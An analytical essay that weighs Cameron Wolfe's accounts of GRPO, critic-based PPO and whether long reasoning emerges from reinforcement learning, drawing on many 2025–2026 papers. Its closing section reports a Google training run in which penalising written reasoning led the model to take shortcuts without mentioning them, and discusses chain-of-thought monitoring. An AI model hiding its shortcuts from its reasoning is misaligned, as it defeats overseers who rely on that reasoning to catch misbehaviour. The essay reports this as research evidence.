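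With Dr. GRPO, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024. Training took about 27 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. This supports Wolfe's hope that people outside the large laboratories can do useful RL research, though the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics.

### Software mismatch and the Olmo 3 recipe

Some instability comes from the training software rather than the formula. Developers usually generate completions with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. Yao and colleagues showed in 2025 that the two programs can assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. In effect, the policy then learns from text generated by a slightly different model. Their remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities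 and caps that ratio so that no single token dominates.

Other teams changed the clipping. Qwen 3's developers used a version that computes one ratio for the whole completion, since the reward also applies to the whole. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found that clipping was removing rare words such as "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, from the update. Its method keeps these words in the update but caps their weight.

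Wolfe presents Olmo 3 as the example of how to combine these repairs. Its developers:

- removed groups whose completions all earned the same reward;
- sampled more prompts to replace them;
- averaged the loss over all tokens in the batch;
- raised the upper clipping limit;
- corrected for the software mismatch with truncated importance sampling;
- dropped the division by the standard deviation;
- dropped the KL penalty.

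The repaired version keeps little of the original GRPO beyond the group average and the clipping inherited from PPO. It still needs no critic, but it has lost much of the simplicity that made GRPO attractive.

### The case for keeping the critic

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) repairs PPO instead. It adds seven techniques, keeps the critic and beats both GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 with the same Qwen2.5-32B model. Qiying Yu, the first author of *DAPO*, also co-wrote *VAPO*. Wolfe gives VAPO's result one line, in a list of GRPO variants, though it directly challenges the case against the critic.

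Critics often fail for reasons that developers can fix. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. Standard PPO collapsed, partly because of the clipping. The critic also predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and a common step that rescales advantages in every batch turned small errors into large updates late in training.

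With these faults repaired, PPO matched or beat Dr. GRPO in larger tests. Both methods used the same total number of completions, but PPO used one per prompt while Dr. GRPO used 16. The rescaling fault resembles the one that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO, where dividing by a small standard deviation also inflates weak signals.

Critics have another advantage when training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. GRPO has to wait for the slowest completion in each group, which may take far longer than the rest. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained on each completion as soon as it finished, using a critic for the baseline. Their method, SAO, scored 29.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 27.0 per cent for an improved GRPO.

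On AIME 2025, plain GRPO reached 84.2 per cent before collapsing at around step 160. Stricter clipping alone raised GRPO to 93.5. SAO with the same clipping but without its critic repairs scored 94.2, and the full method scored 97.3. Clipping therefore made much more difference than the choice between a group and a critic. Plain VAPO also collapsed in this setting, so using a critic without repairs did not prevent collapse.

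The most systematic comparison explains why such results conflict. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, meaning the number of completions per update. GRPO's gradient is noisy but points in the right direction on average. A critic reduces the noise, but its errors can tilt the direction. Larger batches average out noise and do nothing for a tilt. The paper approximates how well an update lines up with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect, as:

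`expected alignment ≈ c / sqrt(1 + ν / B)`

Here c is the alignment of the method's average gradient, ν is its noise and B is the batch size. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With a batch of 128 completions, PPO scores 0.36 and GRPO scores 0.25. With 4,096 completions, PPO scores 0.76 and GRPO scores 0.82.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched a PPO that relied only lightly on its critic at 256 to 1,024 completions, and outperformed one that relied on it heavily at about 1,000. For agents working in a computer terminal, with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, it needed about 2,000 to match PPO. This weakens Wolfe's argument from results on short summaries, because noise tends to matter more as completions get longer. However, the language models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the mathematics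 critic was given the reference answer and a worked solution, an advantage many PPO set-ups lack.

Batch size may also explain part of SAO's lead, since Hou and colleagues compared it with GRPO at 128 completions per update. *DeepSeekMath* used 1,024, and Wolfe warns that using too small a batch is one of the most common mistakes with GRPO.

Wei and colleagues also found that critics give the most benefit for the compute they use when the compute budget is small. This complicates Wolfe's argument that GRPO opens RL to people with few resources, though people without enough memory to hold a critic still can't use one. Smaller critics could ease that problem. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, trains several lightweight critics on different sets of prompts and reports better stability and performance than GRPO. By Wolfe's rule, a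 critic with 3.2 billion parameters would add about 51 GB to the training of a 32-billion-parameter policy, compared with 512 GB for a critic the same size as the policy.

Developers of large open models used both approaches in 2026. Hou and colleagues report that SAO, which uses a critic, was part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.AI. DeepSeek stayed with GRPO for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company used SFT and GRPO to train expert models for different domains, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities.

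## Whether long reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning

Developers who use GRPO or a repaired PPO usually want a model that works through a hard problem at length before answering. Wolfe's third position is that this ability emerges from RL, without anyone showing the model how to reason. There is strong evidence that RL makes long reasoning common and useful, but much weaker evidence that RL creates it from nothing.

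### What o1 changed

An ordinary chain of thought is a short explanation that a model writes before its answer, so that the answer can build on it. In o1, the chain runs to thousands of tokens. Wolfe describes how such a model splits a problem into parts, criticizes its own partial solutions and tries alternatives, which resembles a search more than an explanation. The architecture is unchanged, and the model still generates this text one token at a time.

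OpenAI disclosed that o1 improved with more RL and with more time spent thinking. Wolfe takes these as the two ways to scale a reasoning model, by using more computation in training or more for each answer. The second can mean generating a longer chain of thought, or generating several separate answers and taking a majority vote. If seven of 16 answers agree on the correct number and the other nine all differ from one another, the vote is right even though most of the answers are wrong. But voting can't explain self-correction inside a single chain.

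Wolfe overstates the gain when he writes that the first reasoning models improved reasoning "by several orders of magnitude". The figures in the same post show at most an eightfold gain on the AIME 2024 problems. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of them, and o1 solved 74 to 93 per cent, depending on how much computation it used per answer.

In February 2025, one of the most striking results was o3's 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2 per cent. Wolfe recalls in a footnote that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32 per cent by the end of that year. These scores measure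 how fast reasoning models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from RL.

### The case for emergence

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best evidence for emergence because DeepSeek skipped the stage in which a model could learn to reason by imitation. It ran RL directly on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. One reward checked the final answer, and another, weighted equally, checked that the reasoning and answer were inside the right tags. DeepSeek prompted the model to think before answering, but neither the prompt nor the rewards specified how to think.

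Wolfe reports that the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with a majority vote over 16 answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version that *Nature* published, gives the same starting score and majority-vote result, but 77.9 per cent for single answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, also gives 71.0, so Wolfe did not misreport the figure and DeepSeek seems to have revised it later. The score rose about fivefold in either version, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

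The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek calls a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" an "aha moment". In its example, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The model doesn't identify an error in the printed excerpt, which ends before the answer.

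Guo and colleagues write that the longer thinking was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but they also report doubling the maximum length of an answer during training. At step 8,200 they raised it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The model learned to use the extra tokens without instruction, within a limit the developers set.

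Emergence also seems to depend on a strong base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after large-scale RL. The same base model scored 72.6 per cent after distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, using only SFT on the 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1's third training stage. Even with DAPO's repairs, RL on this model reached only 50 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model could therefore carry out long reasoning that it had not discovered through its own RL.

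The comparison favors the distilled model, which benefits from the RL DeepSeek used to train a teacher about 20 times its size. For a developer with a small model, distillation is still the more efficient choice. Wolfe repeats DeepSeek's caveat that surpassing the best existing models will still require powerful base models and large-scale RL.

### Self-reflection before any RL

If a base model already reflects on its own work, RL may only have made that behavior more frequent. Earlier critics had found signs of such reflection in the base models that outside teams used to imitate DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but had not tested DeepSeek's own. In the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base. They used a list of keywords and a language model as judge to search its answers for self-reflection, and found a fair amount. In one answer about Pascal's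 triangle, the base model writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking", tries again and gives a correct formula for the number of entries.

A base model might have learned to correct itself from the published output of reasoning models. DeepSeek tried to rule that out with a separate RL run on a base model released before o1. But people also correct themselves in ordinary writing, so the model could still have learned to do so in pretraining.

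Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-reflection is associated with more accurate answers. They took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Wolfe quotes the paper as finding that these behaviours "are not positively correlated with higher accuracy", but the paper's March 2025 text says only that they do not necessarily imply higher accuracy.

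The softer wording fits the evidence better, since reflective answers apparently did better on slightly more than half of the questions. The test also can't show whether reflection helps, because a model may reflect mostly when its answer is already going wrong, just as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. Liu and colleagues also say that reflection may help the model explore during training, which their test did not cover.

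GRPO's length bias explains part of the growth in answer length, but probably not all of it. The bias favours short answers among the correct ones, yet correct answers grew from about 620 characters in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 4,970 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, roughly the same eightfold increase as for wrong answers. Answers also grew longer under Dr. GRPO, which removes the bias, though without the runaway growth seen under GRPO. The comparison of the two DeepSeek models also shows that RL did far more than add the word "wait", since it corrected most of the base model's wrong answers.

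The prompt template can also make a base model look worse than it is, which exaggerates the effect of RL. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with its usual template, but 38.2 per cent when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question. With DeepSeek's template, it scored zero. After RL it averaged 51.4 per cent, a gain of 25 points over its score with the usual template but 13 over its score with no template.

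Pretraining had a large effect on what RL could achieve. RL raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, from 3.3 to 6.8 per cent. After extra pretraining on mathematical text, including questions joined to their answers, the model scored 0.1 per cent before RL and 20.7 after, so the score before RL was a poor guide to what the model had learned.

Counting reflective words also has limits. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication by Xie and colleagues in which the model learned complex self-correction without an explicit "aha moment" in its output. A word count would miss that kind of reasoning, and it can also count a stray "wait" as reflection.

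### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

A more demanding test asks whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot solve at all. Pass@1 is the success rate with one answer per problem. Pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct, so it shows what a model can reach with many attempts. RL can raise the first and lower the second, as in this invented example with two problems:

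| | Chance of solving A per try | Chance of solving B per try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the VAPO team) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model gave one answer per problem, but their starting models caught up and overtook them when each gave tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 answers. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved with one answer (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 answers (pass@256) fell.

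The team concluded that RL makes a model find solutions it could already produce more often, without giving it new ones. Six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests it had learned something new from its teacher.

Lucky guesses can inflate mathematics scores on this test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for most of these problems. They checked only a few dozen problems, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and passing a full set of programming tests by luck is nearly impossible.

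Their evidence that the base model already contained the RL-trained model's reasoning is more limited. They measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on only two AIME problems. The main experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more RL would change the result. Their findings therefore do not establish an upper limit for the models of late 2026.

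### Replies and the evidence from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the use of total pass@256 as a measure of new ability. The researchers tracked individual problems through repeated passes over the training data. Some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including problems from a held-out benchmark. But as training went on, the model also lost the ability to solve more and more problems it could solve before. The total can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems, and longer training does not automatically help.

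The choice of problems mattered more. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256. This is good evidence against a fixed boundary, although a model that fails a problem eight times may still solve it once in a hundred attempts.

RL needs an occasional success to learn from, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal argument that no algorithm of this kind can progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a solution. The claim that a base model can already solve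 a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that RL improves small steps the model can already perform, which lets it produce long solutions that were out of the base model's reach in practice. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the solution is about 1 in 70,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the chance becomes about 1 in 13.

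It is less clear whether RL can teach completely new skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but it leaves this question open.

Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in RL and significant by the end. The paper presents this as direct evidence that RL builds some behaviours from scratch, although those features may have been present but unused early on. It also finds that RL amplified other features that the base model already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed which answers a model gives, but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Both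 results can be true, because the second covers only one kind of representation.

Most of this evidence fits the review's summary of the field, which is that RL makes a model choose correct solutions more reliably on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. Wolfe's term "emergence" is fair if it means that nobody programmed the long chains of reasoning into DeepSeek-R1-Zero or trained it on examples of them, but the term overstates the effect of RL if it implies that self-correction was absent before training.

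### How Wolfe's wording changed

In February 2025, Wolfe wrote that reasoning abilities "naturally emerge from pure RL" and called this "an incredible discovery". In the November post on GRPO, Wolfe still wrote that complex reasoning "naturally emerges from large-scale RL training".

In his January 2026 post on fixes to GRPO, Wolfe reported doubts Liu and colleagues had raised ten months earlier: base models already reflect, reflection may not improve accuracy, and the loss inflates response length. Wolfe accepted that RL may emphasize self-reflection "rather than completely" teach it. Yet in the introduction to the same post, he wrote that such behaviour "is naturally developed via large-scale RL training" and cited growing response length as evidence. He added the objections without revising the older account, so a reader who stops after the introduction will miss them.

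DeepSeek also became more cautious in its *Nature* paper, where Guo and colleagues write that self-checking and reflection "seemed to emerge organically" and that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. On this view, RL brings out an ability that pretraining made possible.

### Why laboratories hide the reasoning

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, and Wolfe notes in a November 2025 footnote that most closed models hide theirs. He gives two possible reasons. One is that the unfiltered text may be unsafe to show to users. Laboratories say that the chain helps them monitor a model for harmful behaviour, so they do not apply safety training to it, in case the model learns to leave things out. The other is that hiding the chain makes a model harder to copy. In DeepSeek's distillation, 800,000 examples were enough to teach smaller models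 much of what a far larger one had learned.

An accident at Google supports the technical part of the first reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have taken the fall as a success. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

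RL rewarded reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, and the model learned to write it. Laboratories fear this mechanism, though this was one run with one kind of penalty. DeepSeek-R1's harmlessness reward covered the chain of thought as well as the answer, which may have made the reasoning safer to publish but less reliable as a warning. Even without the penalty, the model left some shortcuts unmentioned, so reasoning that is not directly trained is also an incomplete record.

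Google's result justifies leaving the reasoning out of safety training, but not necessarily hiding it from users. A laboratory could leave the reasoning untrained and still show it to outside researchers, or to users who accept the risk. A company worried about copying might refuse to do even that. A company could have both motives, and Wolfe does not choose between them.
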